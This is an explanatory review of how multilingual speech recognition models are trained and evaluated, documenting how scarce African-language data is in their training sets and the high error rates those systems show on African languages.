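# Under-representation of African languages in multilingual speech models and its effect on accuracy

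## How multilingual speech models are trained and measured

Automatic speech recognition turns recorded speech into written text. For a long time engineers built one recogniser per language, and each needed hundreds or thousands of hours of transcribed recordings. A multilingual speech model is a single neural network that learns from recordings in dozens or hundreds of languages. Developers then adapt it to one language or to "downstream tasks" such as transcription, language identification or speech translation. They hope that what the network learns from well-recorded languages will carry over to the rest, which researchers call transfer.

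That hope is harder to fulfil in sub-Saharan Africa, which has many languages and few recordings. *Automatic Speech Recognition (ASR) for African Low-Resource Languages* (Imam, Belay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 71 studies and found 74 speech datasets covering 111 languages, on a continent with more than 2,000.

### The languages

Estimates of the number of African languages run from about 1,250 to 2,100, and some exceed 3,000, depending on what counts as a separate language rather than a dialect. Niger-Congo is the largest family, with about 600 million native speakers between Senegal and South Africa. Most of its languages are tonal, so a syllable's pitch can distinguish one word from another, and many use prefixes to sort nouns into classes. Its Bantu branch covers much of central, eastern and southern Africa and includes Swahili, Lingala, Ganda, Shona, Zulu and Xhosa. Yoruba, Igbo,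 Wolof and Fula are Niger-Congo languages outside Bantu.

The Afro-Asiatic family has about 400 languages in North Africa, the Horn of Africa, the Sahel and western Asia, including Arabic, Amharic, Hausa, Oromo and Somali. Nilo-Saharan is a proposed family of around 210 languages, including Luo and Kanuri, but many linguists doubt that its members share an ancestor. "Khoisan" is a label of convenience for five groups of languages that nobody has shown to be related. They total some 30 languages, mostly in southern Africa, and are known for their click consonants. Zulu and Xhosa acquired their clicks through contact with Khoisan languages.

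### Learning from recordings without transcripts

Untranscribed speech is far easier to collect than transcribed speech because it can come from sources such as radio archives. Self-supervised pre-training makes use of these recordings. The training program hides parts of a recording and adjusts a network until it can predict them, so the correct answers come from the audio rather than a transcript. The resulting network is a speech encoder, which turns sound into sequences of numbers useful for later tasks.

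Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, set this up as a multiple-choice test. A stack of filters moves along the sound wave and outputs a vector, a list of numbers, every 20 milliseconds. The program hides about 49% of these vectors, in runs that average 299 milliseconds. A Transformer, a type of network that combines information from every position in a sequence, then produces a context vector for each gap. Finally the network has to pick the true segment out of 101 candidates: the real one and 100 distractors from other hidden stretches of the same recording. The loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

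$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

Here $c_t$ is the context vector at the hidden position $t$, $q_t$ is the true segment, the sum runs over all 101 candidates, sim measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, and $\kappa$ is a constant (0.1). The loss is small when the context vector is much closer to the true segment than to the others. Because the distractors come from the same recording, the speaker's voice and the room noise do little to distinguish the true segment, so the network has to rely on the speech sounds. The system forms each candidate by matching a segment of audio to entries in a codebook, a finite set of sound types learned during training.

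*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) replaced the multiple-choice task with labelling. Before training, a clustering algorithm, k-means, sorts the 20-millisecond frames into 100 groups by how they sound. Each frame's group number becomes its label, a rough stand-in for a phonetic symbol. The program then hides stretches of audio, and the network predicts the label of each hidden frame from the audio around it. Next, the researchers cluster the network's internal features into 500 groups and train again on these better labels. Hsu and colleagues argue that it matters more for the labels to be consistent than correct.

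Under either method, the inventory depends on the sounds in the training collection. If a few languages supply most of the frames, they also have the most influence on the clusters, and a sound that is rare in the collection may never get a cluster of its own. Under-representation could plausibly cause errors this way, though the method alone does not show that it does in practice. In *AfriHuBERT*, Alabi, Liu and colleagues (2024) extended an existing encoder to more than 1,200 African languages and dialects, and limited the imbalance by using at most one hour of speech per language to compute new clusters.

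Pre-training reduces the amount of transcribed speech a model needs. Baevski and colleagues pre-trained a model on 53,200 hours of English audiobooks without transcripts, then trained it further on ten minutes of transcribed English (48 recordings). It got 4.8% of words wrong on clean test audio, with help from a separate language model trained on English text. The pre-training speech, the ten minutes and the test audio all came from English audiobooks. The result is often a reason for optimism about small languages, but it doesn't show how well the method works for a language with ten minutes of transcribed speech and none in the pre-training data.

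### From sound to text

An encoder alone cannot write. Developers have to fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller set of recordings with transcripts. The simplest way is to add one output layer and train with connectionist temporal classification (CTC). For every 20-millisecond frame, the new layer gives a probability to each letter, to the space between words, and to a special "blank". Speech has many more frames than letters, so a fixed rule shortens the result: merge repeated letters, then delete the blanks. Take the Swahili word "saa" ("hour"). With "–" for the blank, the frames "s s a a – a a" shorten to "saa", while "s s a a a a a" would give only "sa". Many frame sequences lead to the same word, and the training adds up their probabilities:

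$$P(Y \mid X) = \sum_{A \rightarrow Y} \prod_t p(a_t \mid X)$$

where $X$ is the audio, $Y$ the transcript, and $A$ any sequence of frame labels $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ that shortens to $Y$. Fine-tuning raises this total for the correct transcript. Nobody has to mark where in the recording each letter begins, which saves a great deal of labour.

*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes Whisper, an OpenAI speech recogniser trained from the start on 680,000 hours of internet audio paired with transcripts and cut into 30-second pieces. Automatic filters removed machine-made transcripts and pairs whose speech and text were in different languages, but kept non-English speech with English transcripts for learning translation. Whisper also has an encoder, but a second network, the decoder, writes the text piece by piece, based on the audio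 and the text already written. Special markers at the start of the output specify which of 99 languages is spoken and whether the task is transcription or translation.

A text-generating decoder learns which words tend to follow one another, which helps with unclear audio, but it can also write words that are not in the audio. Early Whisper models tended to insert plausible but almost always wrong speaker names, because many internet transcripts include such names, and the team had to train the models not to do this. A newer design passes the encoder's output to a large language model, which writes the transcript, but this makes transcription slower. *PazaBench* (Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues, 2026) compared 52 recognisers on 39 African languages. The recognisers included two versions of Omnilingual ASR, a system for more than 1,600 languages. The version with a language model had a median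 character error rate of 9% and ran at 7.5 times the speed of speech, while the CTC version of the same size had an error rate of 11% and ran at 128 times the speed of speech.

For under-represented languages, the type of training data matters more than speed. A self-supervised encoder can train on a language with hours of radio but few transcripts, while Whisper can make little use of such data. However, people can use Whisper "zero-shot", as released, without training it themselves. Radford and colleagues consider the need for fine-tuning a crucial weakness of self-supervised encoders, because fine-tuning takes skill and a model can learn quirks of the fine-tuning set that do not hold elsewhere.

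A zero-shot score measures how accurate a released system is for its users. A fine-tuned score measures an encoder together with the recipe used to train it further, and the recipe can affect the score more than the encoder does. In *Linguistically Informed Evaluation of Multilingual ASR for African Languages*, Chen, Adeleke and Downey (2026) kept one encoder frozen and trained only the layers on top of it, using the same Yoruba recordings each time. The system got 84% of characters wrong with a single output layer and 30.5% wrong with two Transformer blocks in its place. Comparing two encoders is therefore informative about their pre-training only if everything after pre-training is the same.

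### Counting errors

Word error rate (WER) compares the system's output with a correct transcript, the reference, and counts the smallest number of changes that turn one into the other:

$$\mathrm{WER} = \frac{S + D + I}{N}$$

$S$ is the number of substituted words, $D$ the number of deleted words, $I$ the number of inserted words, and $N$ the number of words in the reference. Character error rate (CER) has the same formula with characters in place of words.

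CER and WER can differ greatly for the same error. The Swahili sentence "ninakupenda" means "I love you" and is one word of eleven letters: ni- (I), -na- (present tense), -ku- (you), -pend- (love) and a final vowel. If a recogniser gets one letter wrong, the CER is 1/11, about 9%, but the WER is 1/1, or 100%. One wrong letter in the English "I love you" makes one word of three wrong, a WER of 33%. If the recogniser gets every letter of the Swahili right but adds two spaces, writing "nina ku penda", the WER is 300%, because this counts as one substitution and two insertions against a single reference word.

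Word length alone can raise WER substantially. If each letter has a 9% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, a word of $L$ letters is wrong with probability $1 - 0.91^L$, which is 31% for four letters and 65% for eleven. Real errors cluster, which lowers both numbers, but longer words are still more likely to be wrong. *Language Complexity and Speech Recognition Accuracy* (2024) leaves WER out for this reason, and gives the example of Tatar, a Turkic language in which a single word can express what takes seven words in English.

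Spelling conventions add to the problem. "I love you" is one word in Zulu, "ngiyakuthanda", but four in the related language Northern Sotho, "ke a go rata". One wrong letter gives a CER of 8% in both languages, but a WER of 100% in Zulu and 25% in Northern Sotho. *An assessment of orthographic similarity measures for several African languages* (2016) found that several Bantu languages fall between these two conventions, with only some prefixes written as separate words. The effect of spelling on WER is large enough to reverse a ranking. In the per-language results of *Africa-Centric Self-Supervised Pre-Training* (Caubrière and Gauthier, 2024), Zulu has a lower CER than Northern Sotho (9.6% against 11.7%) but a higher WER (44.9% against 38.9%).

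There is also evidence that CER matches readers' judgments of transcripts better than WER does. In *Advocating Character Error Rate for Multilingual ASR Evaluation*, Thennal, Gopinath and colleagues (2024) had 20 people per language rate the output of four recognisers on 50 sentences in English, Malayalam and Arabic. CER rankings agreed better with the human rankings in all three languages. In Malayalam, which has long compound words, the correlation was 0.51 for CER and 0.47 for WER. The advantage is modest, and none of the three languages is from sub-Saharan Africa.

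CER also has faults. It counts a wrong tone mark like any other character error, although two Yoruba words may differ only in that mark. Chen and colleagues measured tone separately and found that the best Yoruba system got the tone wrong on 37% of the syllables that carry it. The writing system affects CER too. Amharic letters stand for a consonant and a vowel together, so one misheard vowel makes the whole character wrong. Muchai and colleagues found that Afro-Asiatic languages had more character errors than their WER would predict. They attributed this to complex scripts and recommend that researchers report both measures. According to Imam and colleagues, most studies of African languages still report only WER.

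Scores also depend on how researchers standardise the text before counting errors. Radford and colleagues standardised spelling and formatting, which cut the WER by up to half on several datasets without any change to the recogniser. Two published error rates for one language are therefore comparable only if the test recordings and the standardisation were the same.

### FLEURS, the common test

Much of the evidence on African languages uses a single public dataset, *FLEURS* (Conneau, Ma and colleagues, 2022). It is based on 2,009 sentences from English Wikipedia that human translators had already put into 101 other languages. The researchers asked three native speakers to read each sentence aloud, and other workers discarded readings that did not match the text. About 21.5% of the sentences had all three readings discarded. The dataset contains roughly 12 hours of speech per language, and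 no speaker appears in both the training and the test portions. Because every language has the same sentences, differences in score cannot come from subject matter.

The sub-Saharan group has 20 languages and 237 hours of training speech. Fourteen are Niger-Congo: Fula, Ganda, Igbo, Kamba, Lingala, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Shona, Swahili, Umbundu, Wolof, Xhosa, Yoruba and Zulu. Amharic, Hausa, Oromo and Somali are Afro-Asiatic. Luo is the only Nilo-Saharan language, Afrikaans is the only Indo-European one, and the group has no Khoisan languages.

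Conneau and colleagues also introduced a distinction that much of the later work depends on. A language is "seen" if a model's pre-training data included speech in it, and "unseen" otherwise. Of the languages in FLEURS, 17 of the 25 Western European ones were seen for their baseline encoder, but only three of the 20 sub-Saharan ones were (Ganda, Swahili and Zulu). The label depends on the model, so Hausa is unseen for that baseline but seen for Caubrière and Gauthier's encoder.

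FLEURS is a narrow test because its recordings are of people reading translated encyclopaedia sentences, which sounds different from ordinary speech. Some of its reference transcripts are also faulty. Alabi and colleagues found sentences in the Yoruba portion with tone marks missing from some or all words, so a system can be marked wrong for spelling a word correctly. When they repeated the comparison on a carefully checked Yoruba dataset, their encoder still beat the one it extended. The faults probably distort the absolute error rates more than the models' ranking.

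### The claim

Caubrière and Gauthier, researchers at the telecoms company Orange, trained an encoder only on speech from sub-Saharan Africa. To explain why, they write that most public multilingual speech models learn mainly from very few languages, "causing their over-representation at the cost of others", and that African languages suffer severely. They add that transfer from resource-rich to resource-poor languages works better when the two share typological features, which are structural traits such as tone or word order. They also note that 48% of the features catalogued in the World Atlas of Language Structures do not appear in existing datasets.

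Counting hours of training data is enough to show whether a few languages dominate it, but it is much harder to establish whether that dominance causes the errors. In the FLEURS baseline, the average character error rate was 10.7% for Western European languages and 15.6% for sub-Saharan ones. Conneau and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the larger amount of untranscribed Western European speech, but the two groups also differ in many other ways, including spelling, word length and transcript quality.

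The similarity half of the claim is less well supported than its wording suggests. Caubrière and Gauthier cite Telmo Pires, Eva Schlinger and Dan Garrette (2019), who studied multilingual BERT, a model of written text, and text captures little of what makes two languages sound alike. "Similar" is also ambiguous. Yoruba and Swahili both belong to the Niger-Congo family, but Yoruba uses three levels of tone to distinguish words and Swahili has no tone. Hausa is tonal like Yoruba but unrelated to it.

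## What the released models were trained on

Counting the hours of training data can settle the first half of Caubrière and Gauthier's claim, that a few languages supply most of it. This is easiest for XLS-R, a multilingual version of wav2vec 2.0 that Meta released in 2021. *XLS-R* (Babu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) lists the hours for each of the model's 128 languages, about 436,000 in total. Twenty-three languages, all European, account for 98% of them. English has 69,493 hours, or 16%, and German, French, Spanish, Italian, Polish and Dutch have over 20,000 each. The other 105 languages have fewer than 9,000 hours combined.

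Twelve of those 105 come from sub-Saharan Africa, counting Madagascar. Together they have 1,916 hours, 0.4% of the total. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, accounts for 1,199 of these. Swahili has 91 hours, Afrikaans and Malagasy 87 each, Somali 82, Hausa and Yoruba 75 each, Lingala 72, Amharic 65, Zulu 56, Shona 24 and Ganda 3. The number of speakers explains little of this. Maltese, with about half a million speakers, has 9,120 hours, a hundred times as many as Swahili. About 372,000 of the 436,000 hours are speeches from the European Parliament, and Maltese is an official language of the European Union. The claim therefore holds for XLS-R, but the EU's official languages dominate rather than English alone.

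Radford and colleagues trained Whisper on roughly 680,000 hours of audio, of which 438,218 hours, or 64%, were English. Another 125,000 hours paired speech in other languages with English text, so 83% of the audio trained the model to produce English text. The remaining 117,000 hours were transcribed speech in 96 other languages.

Very little of the training data is in African languages. Rouditchenko, Khurana and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of Multilingual Self-Supervised and Weakly-Supervised Speech Pre-Training*, count 5.4 hours of Swahili and 4.1 of Afrikaans in Whisper's data. Ten of the 20 sub-Saharan languages in FLEURS have no hours in the data for either Whisper or XLS-R: Fula, Igbo, Kamba, Luo, Northern Sotho, Nyanja, Oromo, Umbundu, Wolof and Xhosa. The whole Atlantic-Congo family, which makes up most of Niger-Congo, has 5.4 hours in Whisper's data and about 1,500 in XLS-R's.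 The Whisper total equals the Swahili figure, which suggests that Yoruba, Shona and Lingala contributed next to no transcribed speech, although Whisper has a language marker for each. They may have contributed speech with English translations, which the count seems to leave out.

These figures describe the 2022 data. *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a paper from Meta, compares its system with a later version of Whisper, large-v3, and puts Whisper's training data at about 5 million hours. The African share of that larger collection may be different.

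### Nine models compared

The count includes seven other models. MMS is Meta's attempt to cover more than 1,000 languages, w2v-BERT 2.0 is a later and much larger Meta encoder, and Omnilingual ASR is the company's newest system. *Google USM* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2023) describes the Universal Speech Model, which Google has not released for download. Carnegie Mellon University produced two encoders, WavLabLM (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2023, *Joint Prediction and Denoising for Large-Scale Multilingual Self-Supervised Learning*) and XEUS (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Robust Speech Representation Learning for Thousands of Languages*). *mHuBERT-147* (Zanon Boito, Iyer and colleagues, 2024) describes a compact encoder trained with HuBERT's method, and Alabi and colleagues later used this encoder as the starting point for AfriHuBERT.

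Few developers add up their data by region, so the African columns have gaps and several entries are minimums. The rows for XLS-R, Whisper and WavLabLM count sub-Saharan languages only.

| Model | Total hours | Languages | African languages | Hours in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XLS-R (2021) | 436,000 | 128 | 12 | 1,916 |
| Whisper (2022) | 680,000 | 99 | at least 8 | 9.5 transcribed, in Swahili and Afrikaans |
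| USM (2023) | 12 million | over 300 | – | – |
| MMS (2023) | 491,000 | 1,406 | over 300 | – |
| WavLabLM (2023) | about 40,000 | 136 | at least 21 | at least 2,346 |
| w2v-BERT 2.0 (2023) | 4.5 million | 143 | – | – |
| mHuBERT-147 (2024) | 90,430 | 147 | 16 | – |
| XEUS (2024) | 1.08 million | 4,057 | about 1,200 | at least 2,800, mostly religious |
| Omnilingual ASR (2025) | 4.3 million | 1,239 identified | at least 445 | at least 7,200 transcribed |

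The largest collections are the hardest for outsiders to check. Chen, Zhang and colleagues compared the openness of multilingual encoders and found that the developers of MMS, USM and w2v-BERT 2.0 had kept their training data private. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many hours of Hausa went into w2v-BERT 2.0, which had the lowest word error rate on African languages of all the encoders that Alabi and colleagues compared. Caubrière and Gauthier limited their claim to public models, the only ones for which outsiders can test it fully.

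Where the data are open, the African share depends heavily on what the developers left out. WavLabLM has 1,984 hours of Kinyarwanda, not many more than XLS-R, yet Kinyarwanda is its second-largest language, with 5% of the hours. This is because Chen, Shi and colleagues used only about 1,000 hours of European Parliament speech, while Babu and colleagues used 372,000 for XLS-R. English still has 23,663 hours in WavLabLM, about 60%. Zanon Boito and colleagues also cut the Parliament recordings, to about 15,500 hours, because they hypothesized that variety of sources matters more than quantity. Niger-Congo is the second-largest language family in their collection, after Indo-European, although audiobooks in eight languages still make up 56% of the hours.

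WavLabLM, XEUS and Omnilingual ASR were also trained on the training portion of FLEURS, so all 20 of its sub-Saharan languages count as seen for these models, even those with about ten hours of speech. Comparing them with XLS-R on FLEURS therefore cannot separate the effect of wider language coverage from that of training on the same kind of recording.

### From few languages to few hours

The number of languages covered is no longer the problem it was in 2021. MMS reached 1,406 languages mainly because Meta's researchers added readings of the New Testament. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* (2023) reports 55,000 hours of these readings in 1,362 languages, with matching text for 49,000 hours in 1,130 of them. The readings average about 40 hours per language and make up only 11% of the training data. *WAXAL* (Diack, Nelson and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 300 of the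 languages with matching text are African. If these languages have a typical number of hours each, they total roughly 13,000 hours. That would be less than 3% of MMS's data but almost seven times the sub-Saharan hours in XLS-R.

Forty hours of scripture are also less varied than forty hours of radio, because the recordings are all of one book and almost always have a single speaker. For 38% of the languages, the only version is dramatised, with background music. A model can still learn a language's sounds from these recordings.

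XEUS covers far more languages, with far less speech in each. Chen, Zhang and colleagues added 7,413 hours of speech in 4,057 languages, an average of under two hours each, to about a million hours from existing datasets. They report that the 50 languages with the most speech make up 99.5% of the data, excluding YODAS, a 422,000-hour YouTube collection whose language labels were too unreliable. That share is probably a little too high, since the largest new source has 6,700 hours in 4,023 languages, about 1% of the data outside YODAS. About 2,000 languages have at least one hour.

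To train AfriHuBERT, Alabi and colleagues used the African part of the same 6,700 hours, which are religious audiobooks from a missionary organisation, Global Recordings Network. After filtering, they had 2,835 hours in 1,230 languages (including Arabic, English, French and Portuguese), an average of 2.3 hours per language. The number of languages is much higher than the 111 that Imam and colleagues found in speech recognition datasets because these recordings have no transcripts.

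The same imbalance exists within Africa. Alabi and colleagues collected about 10,000 hours of speech, but 54% of it comes from Common Voice, NaijaVoices and the South African corpus NCHLT, three sets of read speech that cover at most 17 languages. Kinyarwanda alone accounts for more than 10%. Adding African data therefore does not by itself help most African languages.

Transcribed speech is even scarcer. The Omnilingual ASR data has more than 50 hours of it for 249 languages, between 10 and 50 hours for 881, and fewer than 10 hours for 546. At least 445 of the languages the team tested are African, with 389 in the Atlantic-Congo family and 56 in the proposed Nilo-Saharan family.

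The language counts are also uncertain, because a dataset may list one language and contain another. The Omnilingual team asked speakers to check small samples from 206 languages and found wrong language codes in 20 of them. The Arabic and Fula groups caused particular difficulty. People speak many varieties of Fula across West and Central Africa.

Speech models are no longer trained on only a few African languages, but in every collection whose composition is public, a few languages still account for most of the hours. A "seen" language may have 1,199 hours in a model's pre-training data or only three, and any study that treats the two alike can easily miss an effect of coverage.

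### Why the recordings are so uneven

Model builders mostly reuse speech that others recorded for another purpose, so their data depend on which institutions record and publish speech. The European Parliament publishes its debates with interpretation into the official languages. Volunteers read out-of-copyright books for LibriVox, the source of XLS-R's audiobook collection. That collection has 50,000 hours in eight European languages, and 44,000 of those hours are in English. Few such sources exist for African languages. Chen, Zhang and colleagues used several single-language datasets, including Icelandic parliamentary speech and recordings of Nahuatl, Mixtec, Quechua and Totonac from the Americas, but none in an African language.

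Scraping the web favours languages that people already write online. Radford and colleagues also filtered mismatched speech and text out of Whisper's training data using a spoken-language detector, which they trained on VoxLingua107, a set of YouTube clips in 107 languages. XLS-R's training data also included VoxLingua107 but had no Igbo, Wolof or Xhosa, so the detector cannot have had examples of those languages. A Wolof video with accurate Wolof subtitles would have failed the check or entered the training data labelled as another language.

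Only about half of the world's languages have a formal writing system, according to a figure that Chen, Zhang and colleagues cite from Ethnologue, a reference catalogue of languages. Even where a spelling standard exists, transcription is slow. *Omnilingual ASR* describes recordings commissioned in hundreds of languages and reports that some speakers were not comfortable writing their own language. Others had no device that supported its script, and in some cases a transcriber wrote by hand and someone else typed up the notes later. Inconsistent spelling was among the most common faults.

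Diack and colleagues paid local experts to transcribe speech for WAXAL, a Google-led corpus, but covered only 10–17% of the recordings. When two experts transcribed the same recording, their versions differed in 4.8% of characters. The transcripts are good by the standards of the field, but this disagreement limits how low an error rate on such data can meaningfully go.

Religious organisations have paid for much of this work, which explains why their recordings are used so often. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a speech synthesis project, lists the advantages of scripture for small languages: long recordings, carefully edited text, wide language coverage and nearly the same content in each language. Speech researchers still have to cut the chapters into sentence-length pieces and match these with the text, and the resulting data has the vocabulary and reading style of scripture.

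Licences further limit the choice of training data. Zanon Boito and colleagues used only permissively licensed data, and their model covers all of XLS-R's 128 languages except Zulu, for which they found no open dataset to replace XLS-R's restricted telephone recordings. Licences on African data are often strict. In Alabi and colleagues' table of sources, half of the 10,000 hours, including NaijaVoices and the religious audiobooks, carry licences that allow academic training but bar commercial use without separate permission.

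The Omnilingual team adds two reasons that have less to do with data. Better recognition of a small language barely raises scores on popular benchmarks, so researchers get little credit for it. Some also avoid these languages because they fear taking recordings from a community and giving little back. These reasons are plausible, but they rest on researchers' accounts of their own field. The dominance of parliamentary recordings, audiobooks and scripture is better established, because anyone can check it in the lists of sources.

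### Rebalancing by sampling

Developers who cannot get more hours of a language can still change how often the training program draws on the hours they have. The usual method is temperature sampling. In the form that Alabi and colleagues use,

$$q_i = \frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} p_j^{\alpha}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{d_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{D} d_j}$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of hours in language $i$, $D$ is the number of languages, $p_i$ is the language's share of the hours and $q_i$ is its share of the draws. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At 1 the program draws each language in proportion to its hours, and at 0 it draws all languages equally often. The denominators are the same for every language, so they cancel when we compare two languages:

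$$\frac{q_i}{q_j} = \left(\frac{d_i}{d_j}\right)^{\alpha}$$

XLS-R's training data has roughly 800 times as many hours of English as of Swahili. For two languages with an 800-to-1 ratio of hours, a training program using AfriHuBERT's exponent of 0.8 draws the larger language 210 times as often as the smaller one. The ratio of draws falls to 108 to 1 with mHuBERT-147's exponent of 0.7, and to 28 to 1 with the 0.5 used by XLS-R and Omnilingual ASR.

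XLS-R's developers applied the formula twice, first to the languages within each source and then to the sources. Based on the sources' sizes, we calculate that European Parliament speech makes up 85% of the hours but 59% of the draws. VoxLingua107, which supplies most of the sub-Saharan languages, goes from 1.5% of the hours to about 8% of the draws. It has 107 languages, so each gets less than one draw in a thousand on average. For Yoruba, whose 75 hours probably all come from this source, that is around four or five times its share of the hours, but still very little.

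Sampling also adds no new speech, because it only repeats existing recordings. Zanon Boito and colleagues first tried an exponent of 0.5 and found that 41% of each pass through the data consisted of repeats. They concluded that repeating the same few recordings too often made the model's representations worse overall, so they raised the exponent to 0.7, which cut the repeats to 20%.

Stronger balancing has another drawback when most small languages have only scripture. Meta's team tested several balancing exponents while training a speech recogniser on the transcribed data for *Omnilingual ASR*. Sampling all languages and sources equally worked best for the languages with the least data, but it did worse on noisier speech because it gave too much weight to the New Testament readings. Its character error rate on a set of telephone conversations was 27.6%, against 25.4% for the milder setting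 that the team adopted.

Chen, Shi and colleagues trained WavLabLM on all the data as it stood, then continued for a short time on 2,000 hours from FLEURS and the telephone recordings, which are spread more evenly across languages. This avoided having to choose an exponent. The approach can be used without consistent language labels in the full collection, but it requires a balanced set of recordings for the final stage.

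### New African collections

Several groups have started to record African speech on a larger scale. Diack and colleagues recorded the speech for WAXAL between 2021 and 2024 with five partners, including Makerere University in Uganda, the University of Ghana and the Rwandan company Digital Umuganda. The partners own the recordings they collected. WAXAL's speech-recognition part has about 14,100 hours in 19 languages. That is seven times the amount of sub-Saharan speech in XLS-R's training data and a fifth of the amount of English. The transcribed portion is 2,340 hours from 5,021 speakers.

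Participants described pictures in their own words rather than reading aloud, so WAXAL is closer to everyday speech than FLEURS or the Bible recordings. It averages more than 260 transcribed speakers per language, while a New Testament recording usually has one. Another 247 hours are studio readings for building synthetic voices. Google has released all of it under a licence that permits commercial use.

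African Next Voices aims to record tens of thousands of hours of speech in up to 20 of Africa's most widely spoken languages. Maseno University in Kenya, the University of Pretoria and Data Science Nigeria lead the project. The Gates Foundation is its main named funder, and Meta's team reports supporting it too. The Omnilingual team used 7,200 hours of the recordings in 13 languages, about 550 hours each. That is either 4% or 6% of the team's transcribed data, because the sources in its table add up to 177,700 hours but the table gives a total of 120,710.

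Smaller languages have much less training data. Meta funded an initiative by Lanfrica and NaijaVoices that recorded 11 languages, such as Serer, Nupe and Central Kanuri. These languages have 110 hours in the training data, an average of ten hours each. Meta's own commissioned recordings total 3,350 hours in 348 languages worldwide, also about ten hours each. The original NaijaVoices corpus has 1,874 hours of read speech after filtering, in only three languages: Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

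Common Voice, which volunteers record for the Mozilla Foundation, is the broadest of the collections. Diack and colleagues count more than 19,000 hours in 290 languages, over 80 of them African, but the hours are spread very unevenly. Common Voice is the source of Kinyarwanda's large share in so many models. A campaign in one country gave Kinyarwanda, which has few other recordings, more hours in XLS-R than Hausa, Yoruba and Swahili combined. This is good evidence that organised recording can change a language's position within a few years, though recordings in nearly 180 languages made with Meta's funding add only 1,940 hours to Omnilingual ASR's training data.

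WAXAL's speech-recognition part has no Hausa, Igbo, Yoruba or Swahili, although all four appear among the studio readings. Shona is its only language from southern Africa, and it has no Khoisan languages. Afrivoice, a similar corpus from Digital Umuganda, has about 600 transcribed hours in six languages, four of which (Shona, Lingala, Fula and Malagasy) are also in WAXAL. Projects that choose languages by number of speakers tend to pick the same ones, and the hundreds of languages with two hours of recorded scripture get no more data.

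Even the newer recordings are mostly of one person reading or describing a picture. Conversations, phone calls and speech that mixes two languages are much rarer, though such mixing is common in African cities. Diack and colleagues also warn that WAXAL may not capture the full range of dialects.

Meta's team began pre-training the Omnilingual encoder months before all the partners had delivered their recordings, so the team used some of the new African speech only in the later stage of training, on transcribed recordings. The older encoders in the table were not trained on WAXAL or African Next Voices, and their language coverage will stay the same unless someone trains them further.

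## How accurately released systems transcribe African languages

The best speech recognisers get about one English word in twenty wrong. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on recordings that include audiobooks, meetings and earnings calls. In its March 2026 figures, the best system has an average word error rate (WER) of 5.4%, Whisper-large-v3 has 7.4%, and a 7-billion-parameter version of Omnilingual ASR has 8.1%. Whisper and Omnilingual ASR also list African languages as supported. On spontaneous speech in such languages, researchers have measured WERs of 78% to 117% for Whisper-large-v3 and an average of 52% for Omnilingual ASR.

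### Spontaneous speech in 19 languages

Those measurements come from WAXAL, the corpus of spoken picture descriptions. In *WaxalNet*, Olufemi, Babatunde and colleagues (2026) tested five released recognisers on WAXAL's 19 languages. They also fine-tuned five smaller models on its training portion, which has between 26 and 197 hours per language. They scored every model on the same test recordings, but the two slowest systems transcribed only a random sample of 500 per language. Before scoring, they discarded very short recordings and those whose transcripts would require more than four words a second, mostly because the text was cut off or did not match the audio. They kept accents and tone marks, so a missing mark counts as an error.

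The table gives the WER in percent, with languages ordered by the WER of Omnilingual-7B as Meta released it. A dash means the model does not support the language.

| Language | Whisper-large-v3 | MMS-1B | Omnilingual-7B | Best fine-tuned type (Omnilingual) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malagasy | 100.8 | 41.0 | 21.8 | 11.7 |
| Shona | 110.8 | 33.3 | 25.4 | 21.3 |
| Ganda | – | 32.2 | 31.9 | 11.2 |
| Amharic | 117.3 | 50.5 | 34.1 | 25.0 |
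| Lingala | 78.4 | 29.5 | 35.3 | 30.1 |
| Nyankole | – | 53.3 | 42.9 | 31.2 |
| Oromo | – | 31.9 | 44.6 | 20.7 |
| Akan | – | 57.0 | 47.2 | 29.2 |
| Ewe | – | 50.4 | 49.5 | 29.1 |
| Fula | – | 55.5 | 52.7 | 38.7 |
| Dagaare | – | 46.8 | 54.8 | 28.9 |
| Dagbani | – | – | 59.3 | 29.9 |
| Acholi | – | 51.7 | 60.7 | 33.1 |
| Tigrinya | – | 65.6 | 61.3 | 37.0 |
| Soga | – | 61.4 | 64.1 | 42.8 |
| Masaaba | – | 71.1 | 66.3 | 45.0 |
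| Sidama | – | 33.8 | 72.7 | 28.2 |
| Ikposo | – | – | 84.3 | 69.2 |
| Wolaytta | – | – | 85.2 | 36.6 |
| Average | – | – | 52.3 | 31.5 |

Whisper-large-v3 supports only four of these languages. In three of them, Amharic, Shona and Malagasy, it made more errors than there were words to transcribe, so its output is useless. SeamlessM4T-v2, a Meta model that both translates and transcribes, supports five. Its WER in Ganda was 27.7%, the lowest among the released systems, but it was between 86% and 114% in Shona, Amharic, Oromo and Fula. A developer's list of supported languages is therefore a poor guide to accuracy.

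Including a language in the pre-training data is also not enough to ensure accurate transcription. Olufemi and colleagues note that Omnilingual's data include all 19 languages, yet the 7B model got 85% of words wrong in Wolaytta. Larger models are not always more accurate either. MMS-1B has about an eighth as many parameters as Omnilingual-7B, but both had an average error rate of 47.8% over the 16 languages they share, and MMS-1B's error rate in Sidama was less than half of Omnilingual-7B's.

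Fine-tuning made more difference than model size. After training on WAXAL, Whisper-Tiny, with 38 million parameters, averaged 44.8%, lower than the released Omnilingual-7B, which is about 200 times larger. The best fine-tuned models, Omnilingual systems with 1.6 billion parameters, averaged 31.5%, and a single model for all 19 languages did almost as well as one per language. The gain over the best released system ranged from almost 49 points in Wolaytta to nothing in Lingala, where MMS-1B as released was slightly better than every fine-tuned model. Olufemi and colleagues think this range reflects how unevenly the pre-training data represent these languages, which is plausible, but they do not compare the gains with hours of pre-training speech.

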